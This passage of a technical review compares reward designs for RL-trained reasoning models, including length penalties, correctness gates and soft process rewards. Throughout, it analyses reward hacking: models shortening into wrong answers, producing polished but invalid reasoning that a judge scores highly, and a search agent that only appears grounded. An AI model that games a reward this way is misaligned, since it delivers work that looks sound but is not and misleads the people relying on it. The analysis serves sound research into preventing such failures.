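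The code may have used the sign from the theory, in which case the formulas in the appendix are wrong. The results fit the published formula slightly better. If that formula is accurate, a larger $\beta$ should slow the shortening. Accuracy started to collapse at step 600 with $\beta = 0.01$, at step 800 with 0.05 and at step 1,000 with 0.10. Three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so it is only weak evidence against the explanation that wrong answers drove the collapse. Lee and colleagues expected larger values to speed up the collapse.

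If the formulas are accurate, the reward favoured short wrong answers in only one of the study's runs, so the other collapses must have another cause, most likely the pressure on correct answers.

Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with continuous length terms on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six that were gated or used fixed thresholds. This would be strong evidence if it came from fourteen independent runs, but they describe only eleven configurations, or twelve if the two gated seeds are counted separately. Their appendix gives formulas for nine methods, none of which is a fixed threshold.

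### A bonus that backs off

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), keeps the gate and adjusts the brevity bonus during training:

1. A wrong answer earns no length reward. A correct one earns $1 + \alpha_t\,g(\ell/B_t)$, where $B_t$ is a token budget, $\alpha_t$ is a weight, and $g$ falls from 1 for an empty response to 0 for one that uses the whole budget.
2. The budget is 85% of a moving average of the reasoning length of correct answers, but never less than 512 tokens.
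3. The weight starts at 0.02. After 200 steps it begins to grow by 2% at each adjustment, up to 0.5. If average accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps, it shrinks by 5% instead, down to a minimum of 0.01.

Every token saved is worth the same under the original bonus, $0.3(1 - \ell/L)$. The moving budget is supposed to prevent a runaway process in which small savings earn ever larger bonuses, but it makes each token worth more as the budget shrinks, because each token becomes a larger share of it. The average correct answer also stays about 18% over budget, however short answers become, until the budget reaches its minimum.

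The published version of $g$ also needs a cut-off:

$$g(x) = \frac{\log(1 + 5(1-x))}{\log 6}$$

This expression is undefined once a response exceeds its budget by 20% or more, because it takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number. Since the budget is 85% of the average, any correct answer at least 2% longer than average reaches that point. The code presumably limits $g$ somewhere, and the choice of limit matters. For instance, if every response over budget earns 0, long correct answers are all treated alike.

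Group normalisation limits the effect of reducing the length-penalty weight $\alpha_t$ when accuracy falls. The weight cancels in an all-correct group, so cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves the advantages unchanged, and the reduction helps only in mixed groups. A slow decline also fails to trigger the reduction. A model could lose 1.9 points of accuracy every 100 steps while the weight kept rising.

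The single ACOER run did well all the same. The table gives accuracy and tokens at step 1,200, except for the run with only a correctness reward, for which Lee and colleagues report step 1,000:

| | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% / 5,553 | 76.4% / 7,958 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 55.3% / 9,579 |
| Correctness reward only | 88.8% / 4,091 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
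| Fixed gated bonus, seed A | 84.4% / 2,255 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 33.2% / 4,767 |
| ACOER | 88.4% / 2,134 | 78.1% / 3,509 | 36.7% / 8,922 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

ACOER used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the original model and got two fewer problems right out of 500. It shortened responses to easy problems by the largest percentage. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels, responses fell from 2,814 tokens to 603 with no change in accuracy. On the hardest, they fell from 8,404 to 3,986, and accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 74.6%.

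That drop amounts to about five problems, so it is weak evidence that shorter reasoning reduces accuracy. On MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 competition problems, accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences of one or two points are too small to be reliable with test sets of this size.

The comparison with the fixed bonus is more striking, especially on OlympiadBench, where ACOER used slightly more tokens and scored 22 points higher. This suggests that both the length of a response and how the model reaches that length matter. One ACOER run avoided collapse, but that could be luck, since one of the two runs with a fixed gated bonus also avoided it by the paper's definition.

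### Penalties on wrong answers that did not end in collapse

Several developers have penalised wrong answers for length without reporting a collapse. Lee and colleagues expect no collapse when the penalty has a fixed threshold, because its slope with respect to length is zero almost everywhere, so no feedback loop can form.

GRPO compares only the rewards of the rollouts it has sampled, so it never uses that slope. If only one of 16 wrong answers exceeds a length threshold, it gets an advantage of −3.87 whatever the size of the penalty. A threshold is safer because the pressure to shorten responses ends once they are all below it. The 4,000-token limit that Liu and colleagues used without a correctness gate behaved this way. It lowered accuracy on the hardest problems by several points, but the model continued to reason.

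In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used a sloping penalty with a similar stopping point. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow on mathematics, code, puzzles, instruction following and function calling, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The penalty is zero up to 14,000 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 at the limit, so a wrong answer of 15,000 tokens receives a reward of −0.5. Wrong answers always receive the full penalty for their length, while correct answers to hard problems receive a smaller one.

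The model became more accurate on all four tests and used fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% while the average response length fell from 16,600 to 11,300 tokens. A version trained without any gate, which applied the same length penalty to right and wrong answers, scored 71.7% on AIME with 11,100 tokens. This version was more accurate than the original model on coding (67.7% against 61.4%) and slightly less accurate on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

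Neither version learned to give up quickly. On the six AIME problems that the ungated version solved least often, its wrong answers averaged 22,810 tokens, and those of the main version 27,590. (The tests allowed 32,000 tokens.)

A penalty that starts at 14,000 tokens creates no incentive to shorten a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens. Yet on GPQA, the ungated version's average response dropped from 10,500 tokens to 4,500. Most of that shortening must have had another cause, perhaps the training algorithm, or the correctness reward if wrong answers tended to be longer. Pardinas and colleagues used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole responses rather than single tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes a tendency towards ever shorter responses to GSPO's clipping rule, so GSPO probably does not explain why the model avoided collapse.

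*Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, also applies a length penalty to both correct and wrong answers. The penalty is zero until an answer is twice as long as the reference answer, so a very short wrong answer gains nothing over one of moderate length. The penalty then grows to a maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length.

Penalties without a stopping point are a harder test of the claim. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained the same Qwen3-1.7B, also in groups of 16, with the reward

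$$R = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(\rho, \tfrac{1}{16}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the pass rate. This charges wrong answers for every token, including in groups where every answer is wrong. They do not report a collapse for this model, but they trained it for only 180 steps. In Lee and colleagues' study, every run still scored above 86% at step 400, including the four that later collapsed.

Nohara and colleagues had one training run fail with this penalty, on another small model. They link the failure to a sudden mismatch between the probabilities computed by the rollout software and those computed by the training software. When they restarted the run with identical settings, it finished normally, so the outcome of a single run is weak evidence.

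In earlier experiments with untuned Qwen3-1.7B, Lee and colleagues also saw response length and accuracy fall together when they made many updates on each batch of rollouts. The decline stopped when they made one update per batch. Batch settings can therefore cause a decline that looks a lot like the start of length collapse. They used identical settings in all their runs, so this could not explain differences between their rewards, although the settings could make every reward more fragile.

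*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalized wrong answers only when they were longer than the group's average, much as *Kimi k1.5* did with the midpoint. Because the average falls as responses shorten, this penalty also has no fixed length at which it stops. The paper reports shorter responses and higher accuracy for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. For the smallest model, length fell by 20% and accuracy rose by 8.7%.

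Jiang and colleagues' result is weak evidence that training was stable, because they discarded checkpoints with unusual response lengths and chose the most accurate of the rest. If a run had collapsed late in training, they would have reported a checkpoint from before the collapse. Lee and colleagues' runs would also look fairly good under this rule. At step 400, their version of ReCut scored 87.6% on MATH-500 with 2,487 tokens, less than half the original length.

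A stopping point and a short training run thus seem the most likely reasons why these penalties did no visible harm. However, none of the studies isolates the effect of either factor, and they also differ in model size, training data and learning rate. Lee and colleagues tested only one model, with LoRA, and repeated only the gated-reward run, once. They estimate that each run takes about 48 GPU-hours. Ten runs with a gate and ten with a penalty that clearly favours short wrong answers would take about 960 GPU-hours and would give a much better estimate of how often a gate prevents collapse.

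## Gates and penalties that depend on how hard the problem is

A correctness gate stops a model from earning a brevity bonus for wrong answers, but shorter correct answers still earn more than longer ones. If the model learns to write less on every problem, it can lose the long reasoning that only hard problems need. Some developers therefore make the length reward depend on the problem as well as the response.

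Dai and colleagues reported such a loss in May 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with Arora and Zanette's capped penalty, under which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. On AIME 2024, accuracy had dropped from 74.1% to 32.1% by the end of the run, and the average response had shrunk from 15,326 to 2,037 tokens.

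This penalty depends only on relative length, so a correct answer of average length earns 0.9 whether the average is 9,000 tokens or 900. The model therefore remains under pressure to shorten its answers, however short they already are.

### A second gate for the whole problem

Dai and colleagues' remedy, GRPO-λ, adds a gate that opens only for the problems the model solves most reliably:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of the 128 problems in a batch.
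2. The algorithm ranks the problems by pass rate.
3. In the top 20%, correct answers get the length penalty as before.
4. In the other 80%, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever their length.

On a problem that the model always solves, the plain 0/1 reward produces no update, so a length reward there has no correctness signal to compete with. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for three of the five tests, and average accuracy over all five:

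| Training of Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.4% / 2,370 | 93.4% / 5,577 | 74.1% / 15,326 | 81.9% |
| Plain GRPO | 95.8% / 2,355 | 94.4% / 5,440 | 72.7% / 15,154 | 82.3% |
| Gated penalty, before the collapse | 95.4% / 1,323 | 94.2% / 2,874 | 71.9% / 9,266 | 81.9% |
| Gated penalty, same steps as GRPO-λ | 94.6% / 250 | 86.0% / 507 | 32.1% / 2,037 | 68.5% |
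| GRPO-λ | 95.5% / 1,114 | 96.0% / 2,990 | 74.4% / 8,714 | 83.4% |

GRPO-λ cut responses to 52.7% of their original length on average, and accuracy was still stable after 100 steps. The ordinary gated penalty reached 55.3% before it collapsed, with average accuracy 1.5 points lower. A developer who watched accuracy and stopped that run in time would have got nearly the same reduction in length, so the main benefit of the second gate in this experiment was that nobody had to do this.

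It is less clear why the second gate worked. It may matter which fifth of the problems gets the length penalty, or only that the other four-fifths do not. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because GRPO-λ penalised only about 2,560 groups in 100 steps, while the ordinary run had already penalised 5,120 when its accuracy began to fall. A run that penalised a random fifth would separate them. Dai and colleagues mention that accuracy was hard to maintain when the penalised share was too large, which fits both explanations.

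Similar collapses have occurred in later work. One of Lee and colleagues' two gated runs collapsed, and in *Step-GRPO* (2026) accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as a fixed length penalty shortened the responses. These results support GRPO-λ's diagnosis of the problem but not its remedy. There seems to be no well-known independent replication of GRPO-λ, although one may exist.

### Scaling the penalty by the pass rate

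GRPO-λ turns the length penalty on or off for each problem, while other methods vary its strength. The usual argument for varying it, given in *PACE* (2026), is that a penalty small enough for long correct answers to hard problems is too weak to remove unnecessary length from answers to easy ones. Under GRPO, this argument doesn't hold for problems that the model always solves, because group normalisation scales even a tiny penalty up to full strength.

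Peng and colleagues multiply the length term by the pass rate. Their method, DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage), calculates the advantage of a correct response as

$$A_i = \left(c_i - \bar{c}_{-i}\right) - \beta\,\rho\,\left(u_i - \bar{u}_{-i}\right), \qquad u_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma_\ell}\right).$$

The first bracket compares the response's correctness with the average of the other responses in the group. The second compares the response's length score $u_i$, which runs from 0 for very short to 1 for very long, with the average of the other *correct* responses. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ also cover only correct responses, which was meant to fix the supposedly diluted baseline. Wrong answers get no length term. When two of eight responses are correct, the pass rate $\rho$ reduces the length term to a quarter of its full strength.

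Peng and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They compared DDCA with a plain gated penalty under GRPO and with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, without a length reward:

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before training | 81.2% / 1,683 | 21.9% / 12,158 |
| No length reward | 85.1% / 1,921 | 25.0% / 11,202 |
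| Plain gated penalty | 76.1% / 421 | 23.3% / 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% / 1,211 | 26.5% / 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, before training | 86.9% / 1,700 | 31.1% / 8,301 |
| No length reward | 87.2% / 1,424 | 30.8% / 7,994 |
| Plain gated penalty | 77.2% / 224 | 27.5% / 6,437 |
| DDCA | 86.9% / 672 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, DDCA was more accurate than the plain penalty on both tests with both models. The plain penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easy test, by 9 to 10 points compared with training without a length reward. This fixed penalty was therefore much too harsh on easy problems, although Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too lenient on easy problems and too harsh on hard ones.

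DDCA probably avoided this because it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying by the pass rate can't explain it, since the pass rate is close to 1 on easy problems. When all eight responses are correct and half of them are short, GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. With $\beta = 0.2$, DDCA gives them about +0.05 and −0.05. The correctness advantages shrink much less, from ±1 in GRPO to ±0.57 in DDCA when half the responses are correct.

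In a more direct test, removing the pass-rate factor lowered accuracy on AIME from 26.5% to 21.9% but left it at about 86% on MATH-500. This is the best evidence that pass-rate scaling protects accuracy on hard problems, but it has the same weakness as the GRPO-λ comparison. The factor is at most 1, so removing it strengthens the overall penalty. A fair test would also lower $\beta$ to keep the average penalty constant.

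The AIME scores are also noisy. When Peng and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.5, AIME accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1%. Even the best of these scores is 1.6 points below DDCA's main result, a larger gap than DDCA's lead over training without a length reward.

### A penalty that relaxes near the limit

Pardinas and colleagues include the pass rate, $\rho$, in the reward itself. For correct answers, they multiply the *Apriel-Reasoner* length penalty, which rises from 0 at 14,000 tokens to 1 at 16,000, by $\rho^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 1$. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens would earn 0.5 under the unscaled penalty, but it earns 0.875 under the scaled one if only four of 16 responses to the problem are correct.

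On AIME 2025, the scaled version was 6.6 points more accurate than the fixed one and used only 2% more tokens. On three other tests, it gained 0.9 to 3.1 points. This comparison is more reliable than most because the two versions used the same model, data and algorithm, and each AIME figure averages ten rounds of answers from each of two training runs.

Pardinas and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. On the six hardest, the scaled version wrote longer responses and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. On easier problems, its correct responses were shorter than the fixed-penalty model's. Both findings fit the idea that scaling shifts effort toward harder problems.

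However, almost any other model would look better on problems selected because one model did worst on them, since some of those poor results were bad luck. The six problems also account for only about 2.4 of the 6.6 points gained. The rest came from problems that the fixed-penalty model solved more often, where scaling changes the penalty less.

### Rescaling by average length

GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), the method of Li and colleagues, divides the task reward by $1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group. It does not use the pass rate. An extra 500 tokens on a problem with an average of 1,000 raise the divisor as much as an extra 5,000 on a problem with an average of 10,000. Hard problems get a larger allowance because the model already writes more on them.

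Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ in a short calibration phase. They take the largest value at which a response with the highest reward and average length would still get a non-negative advantage in nearly all groups (for instance, 99.9% of them).

Suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct. Eight of the correct responses are half the average length, and the other seven and the wrong one are 1.5 times the average. At $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct response of average length would get a reward of 0.75, above the group mean of 0.72. At $\alpha = 1$, it would get 0.50, below the mean of 0.51, so training would make such a response less likely. Even at $\alpha = 0.33$, the seven long correct responses get 0.67 and therefore have negative advantages.

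Li and colleagues prove that the condition can't hold when every response in the group is correct, unless all the responses are the same length. They discard all-correct groups, so their method applies no length pressure where GRPO-λ and DDCA apply the most.

On the 2025 AIME, GR³ raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.4% to 46.9% and cut its responses from 14,032 tokens to 8,582. Plain GRPO reached 44.7% with 12,540 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR³ was slightly less accurate than GRPO (41.6% versus 42.4%) but used about a third fewer tokens.

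### How the gate opens and closes during training

If a model solves a problem in two of 16 attempts early on, eight later, and finally all 16, DDCA's length multiplier rises from 0.125 to 0.5 and then to 1. If the model then shortens its reasoning too far and four attempts fail, the multiplier drops to 0.75. In principle, this protects the model from excessive shortening, because the failures weaken the pressure to shorten.

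The drop in the multiplier has little effect. With $\beta = 0.2$ and half the correct answers short, the difference in advantage between short and long correct answers falls only from 0.10 to 0.08. The return of the correctness signal has a much larger effect, because right and wrong answers now differ by 1.07 in advantage. If the failures are mostly short responses, this difference pushes the model back towards longer ones.

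Ordinary GRPO with a gate already has a stronger version of the same mechanism. With a brevity bonus of 0.3, the difference in advantage between short and long correct answers is 2 when all 16 attempts succeed, but 0.58 when four fail, because the wrong answers increase the standard deviation. Dai and colleagues' ordinary run still collapsed, so making length pressure depend on the pass rate is not enough to prevent a collapse. The amount of pressure on problems that the model always solves may matter more, and all three remedies limit it. DDCA keeps the length advantages small, GRPO-λ applies them to at most a fifth of the batch, and GR³ discards the groups for those problems.

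Because GRPO-λ's gate ranks problems against each other, about 26 of the 128 always get the length penalty, even if the model's pass rate has halved on every problem. A fixed threshold, such as a pass rate of 75%, would remove the penalty in that case. As another safeguard, Dai and colleagues suggest that future work switch back to plain GRPO with a suitable length limit when a model comes close to collapse.

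A gate can also work without a pass rate. Li and colleagues used GR³ to train chat models with a learned reward that could take any value between 0 and 1. Responses got longer as their quality improved, then shorter once quality levelled off. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, from 77.2 to 92.8, while response length barely changed (1,171 tokens before and 1,178 after). Plain GRPO doubled the length and reached a score of 90.6.

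Li and colleagues explain that the length signal grows with the reward it multiplies. But a reward that rises from 0.5 to 1 only doubles that signal, and with the $\alpha$ of 0.00133 they used for chat, halving the length of an average response changes its reward by less than 0.1%. The signal probably became important only when the responses in a group had nearly equal rewards and normalisation magnified the remaining differences.

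They also tried hard gates that applied the length term only when the reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried led to lower rewards than plain GRPO, and responses became shorter than the original model's.

### Do fixed penalties hurt easy problems or hard ones?

Three studies tested gated penalties of constant strength and found the damage in different places. The table shows accuracy and tokens before and after training:

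| Study and model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 8B | GSM8K: 95.4% / 2,370 → 94.6% / 250 | AIME 2024: 74.1% / 15,326 → 32.1% / 2,037 |
| Peng and colleagues, 1.5B | GSM8K: 81.2% / 1,683 → 76.1% / 421 | AIME 2025: 21.9% / 12,158 → 23.3% / 10,160 |
| Li and colleagues, 1.5B | MATH-500: 83.9% / 5,399 → 60.5% / 1,265 | AIME 2024: 30.0% / 16,531 → 41.3% / 10,412 |

Dai and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy on the hard test and almost none on the easy one. The smaller models did the reverse. One of them, asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single line of wrong algebra and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

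The token counts explain part of the difference. The small models still wrote about 10,000 tokens on AIME, so they had kept their long reasoning for hard problems, while the 8B model had lost it on easy and hard problems alike. The 8B model could also solve grade-school problems in 250 tokens, which the small models apparently could not.

It is unclear why the shortening spread to hard problems in only one of the three studies. The choice of training problems may partly explain it. Dai and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved two to six times in eight attempts, so it trained on few very hard ones. Peng and colleagues trained on past competition problems, many of which their small model presumably failed most of the time.

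Li and colleagues attribute the damage on easy problems to the penalty's formula, which divides length differences by their standard deviation. When a model's answers to an easy problem are all about the same length, a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. This explanation is plausible for groups with at least one wrong answer, but when every answer is correct, GRPO's own division by the standard deviation of rewards has the same effect under any penalty formula, including GR³'s. If the run with the older penalty kept all-correct groups, discarding them may explain much of GR³'s better result on MATH-500 (88.7%).

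### Does the pass rate measure difficulty?

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025), which also sets its length penalty by the pass rate, claims that models trained this way develop "genuine difficulty calibration". Peng and colleagues' token counts are a reason for caution about this claim. Before training, the first of their models already separated easy problems from hard ones, writing about 7 times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K. The ratio rose to 8 after training with DDCA, which scales the penalty by the pass rate, and to 24 with the plain, fixed penalty.

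A pass rate depends on both the problem and the model, so the pass rate on a single problem can rise from 5% to 95% during training. This is useful if the aim is to avoid penalizing length until the model has learned to solve the problem. But to set a length penalty well, a developer needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose by giving a shorter response, which the pass rate does not measure.

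*PACE* assumes that problems with high pass rates need less reasoning. This is often true, but long routine calculations are an exception. A model may get one right every time and still need 3,000 tokens, and a pass-rate gate would apply full length pressure until the model started making mistakes. Guessing can also inflate the pass rate. On a question with two options, a model that guesses at random has a pass rate of about 50%, which gives it half of the length reward under DDCA.

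A low pass rate does not prove that a model needs more tokens. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) examined a 14-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME 2025 questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On 72% of these questions, longer responses were more likely to be wrong than shorter ones. The model may write more when it can't find a solution, so cutting those responses short would not necessarily help. But a gate that stays closed on such questions withholds the reward from short, correct solutions.

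Small groups also make the estimate noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, about 29% of its groups of eight attempts will have a pass rate of at most 25% or at least 75%. A rule that picks the top 20% of a batch will favour problems on which the model got lucky. This matters especially when a developer has already restricted the training set to problems of medium difficulty, as Dai and colleagues did.

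*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses each response's length instead of the pass rate. Its length term is $1 + \alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$, so with $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 raises the term from 1.5 to 2, while cutting one from 10,000 to 5,000 raises it only from 1.01 to 1.02. The term therefore puts almost no pressure on long reasoning to get shorter. The drawback is that removing each additional token increases the term by more as answers get shorter, so very short answers get the largest reward.

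Even with an accurate measure of difficulty, the effect would extend to harder problems too. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem and trained on only the shortest four for problems in the easiest quarter, the shortest six for the next quarter and the shortest eight for the harder half. They updated the quartiles during training. This should have shortened reasoning most on easy problems.

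Compared with ordinary GRPO, however, the method removed 37.7% of the length that reinforcement learning had added on easy AIME problems and 60.3% on very hard ones. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write shorter responses on easy problems and then did the same on hard ones. This did not reduce accuracy on the very hard problems (27.0% against 26.6% with GRPO).

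## Loosening the gate on rewards for reasoning quality

A model can exploit a length reward by writing less, but to exploit a process reward it has to write reasoning that gets a high score without being any sounder. A hard gate limits this by ignoring the process scores of wrong answers. It also discards any useful information in those scores, and some developers have tried to keep part of it.

### Two comparisons of hard gates, soft gates and no gate

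Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 105 problems in three parts. The last part usually asks for a proof of a stated claim, so a model can copy the claim as its conclusion and fill the middle with invalid steps. The judge, OpenAI's language model o3-mini, compared each proof with a reference solution, marked it right or wrong, and scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. The test had 46 problems:

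| Gate | Accuracy | Correct out of 46 | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The hard gate leads by two or three problems. Its result is the average of three training runs, which solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Three runs of a baseline trained without hints solved 11, 15 and 16, so chance alone can produce a lead this small.

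The hard gate may also have benefited from tuning. Tu and colleagues tried it with nine combinations of settings, apparently on the same test problems, and accuracy ranged from 39.37% to 45.65%. Three of the nine did worse than the soft gate.

The 0% in the last column cannot be a measured rate. The judge gives whole-number scores, so if no wrong answer scored 3 or higher, wrong answers averaged at most 2. With 45.65% of answers right, the overall average could then be at most 3.37, even if every right answer scored 5, but Tu and colleagues report 3.89. The 0% probably means that no wrong answer earned any reward for its process score, which is true of a hard gate by definition. The soft gate's figures are also inconsistent, because they allow an average of at most 3.35 and the reported average is 3.45.

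Tu and colleagues used groups of only two rollouts, which limits what their experiment can test. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response earned more. If one is right and the other wrong, the right one earns more with or without a gate, assuming the ungated sum used the same weights. With those weights, a right answer earns at least 0.7, and a wrong one earns at most 0.3 because the judge may not give it a score above 3. If both are right, the one with the higher process score earns more in every version.

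The versions therefore differ only when both answers are wrong. The hard gate then produces no update, while the other two rewards give the better-scored wrong answer the full advantage. As long as the soft gate gives a higher reward for a higher score, it should train the model just as having no gate would, and the one-problem difference between them is probably chance. The experiment tests whether a model should learn from the better-scored of two wrong proofs. The hard gate, which prevents this, did better, but by a margin too small to rely on.

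Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, made a similar comparison for programming, where tests decide whether an answer is right. To train their scoring model, they had a language model write an explanation of how to solve a problem, then improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws. The scoring model learned to give the better text of each pair the higher score. Their reward, which they call consistency-gated, is a hard gate with an ungated format reward:

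$$R = f + c + c\,p,$$

where $f$ is 1 for the right format, $c$ is 1 if the code passes every test, and $p$ is a process score between 0 and 1.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on a set of coding benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO without the process score. On LiveCodeBench, the model also used 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without the process score. Even with the gate, the process score can still separate better from worse reasoning when every program in a group is correct and plain GRPO provides no learning signal.

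Fan and colleagues then compared three rewards over 500 training steps: the hard gate, a plain sum that added $p$ whether or not the code worked, and a soft gate that multiplied $p$ by the share of tests passed. The hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench and the plain sum did worst, although the paper gives these results only as curves. The process reward rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps under the plain sum, while accuracy stagnated. It grew slowly under the hard gate, and accuracy improved with it.

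Even in the plain sum, a wrong program cannot earn more than a right one, since the most it can get is 2 and a right one gets at least 2. But training can still favour it. Take a group of eight with one correct program, whose reasoning scores 0.2. Four of the wrong programs come with polished reasoning that scores 1, and three with plain reasoning that scores 0.2. If each wrong program passes half the tests, the advantages are:

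| Reward | Right, plain reasoning | Wrong, polished reasoning | Wrong, plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.15 | 0.67 | −1.28 |
| Soft gate | 2.23 | 0.18 | −0.99 |
| Hard gate | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The plain sum makes polished wrong answers much more likely, and the soft gate makes them slightly more likely. This matches the ranking of the three rewards.

The scoring model was also not very accurate. Fan and colleagues checked by hand 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning. The scoring model picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger general model, and 50% for guessing. A policy that optimises such a score on wrong answers can easily find text that scores well without being soundly reasoned. Better scoring models might make soft gates safer, but neither experiment tested this.

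### A search agent with five rewards

Verma describes a reward that could fail in more ways. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Its correctness reward was the F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the reference. Verma added a reward for using words from the retrieved passages (grounding) and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed search commands.

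In the first version, the reward was a weighted sum of all five. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

According to Verma, the model learned to look like a good researcher by searching a lot and producing answers that seemed grounded. The figures for step 1,000 support only part of this. About 88% of the answers were grounded, but the model made only about one search per question. It had probably learned to search as little as possible to avoid the search penalty.

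The new reward was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $A$ is the sum of the four auxiliary terms. The factor in front of $A$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

The gate looks less decisive in a later set of comparisons, where removing the auxiliary rewards did more harm than removing the gate. The run without the gate did not collapse, though Verma describes it as declining and worse than the gated run. The run with only the F1 reward, and so no auxiliary rewards, made many pointless searches before it collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600.

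The measurements are also uncertain. The final gated agent averaged 30.8% accuracy in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma has not found out why the results differ. That gap is larger than the ungated run's drop from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The formula gates the penalties as well as the reward, so a model that gives a completely wrong answer receives no extra penalty for making twenty useless searches or failing to write a valid search command. A one-sided gate like the one in *Kimi k1.5* would keep these penalties. For agents that navigate websites, Verma recommends penalizing invalid or unsafe actions whether or not the task succeeds.

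### Does a gate have to be smooth?

Verma argues that a hard gate makes training unstable because the reward jumps from 0 to 1, and that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO never differentiates the reward. The reward affects only the advantage, a number that the algorithm computes after the response is finished, while the derivative applies to the probability of the response. The expected reward,

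$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,R(o),$$

changes smoothly with the parameters $\theta$ even if $R$ jumps, because changing $\theta$ only changes how often each response occurs. The ordinary 0/1 correctness reward jumps in the same way, and GRPO learns from it. F1 moves in jumps too, since it depends on how many words match.

The smooth gate does provide partial credit. In Verma's example, an agent asked about the capital of Burkina Faso replied with a sentence beginning "Ouagadougou is the capital". The answer is right, but it does not match the reference exactly, and its F1 is only 0.31. A hard gate based on exact matches would withhold the whole grounding reward, whereas the smooth gate lets 18% of it through. Softening a gate therefore makes sense when the verifier often rejects correct answers.

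The sigmoid contributes little to this. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, $\sigma(F_1)$ rises only from 0.5 to 0.73, so multiplying the auxiliary terms by F1 alone would have nearly the same effect.

A nearly closed gate can also have a large effect if training divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.1, and half of them have auxiliary terms worth 0.4 while the rest have none. The gate lets through only about 5% of the auxiliary terms, so the rewards are 0.121 and 0.100, but the normalised advantages are still +1 and −1. With this normalisation, Verma's claim that the gate removes the incentive to collect auxiliary rewards on wrong answers holds only when F1 is exactly zero. Closing the gate completely below some minimum F1 would be safer.

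### Using process scores when every answer is wrong

The best argument for loosening a gate is that a hard gate leaves every advantage at zero on problems the model never solves. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a 0/1 reward, and about 70% of the training steps had no correct answer. Verma nearly abandoned the run before noticing that the model was learning from the other 30%.

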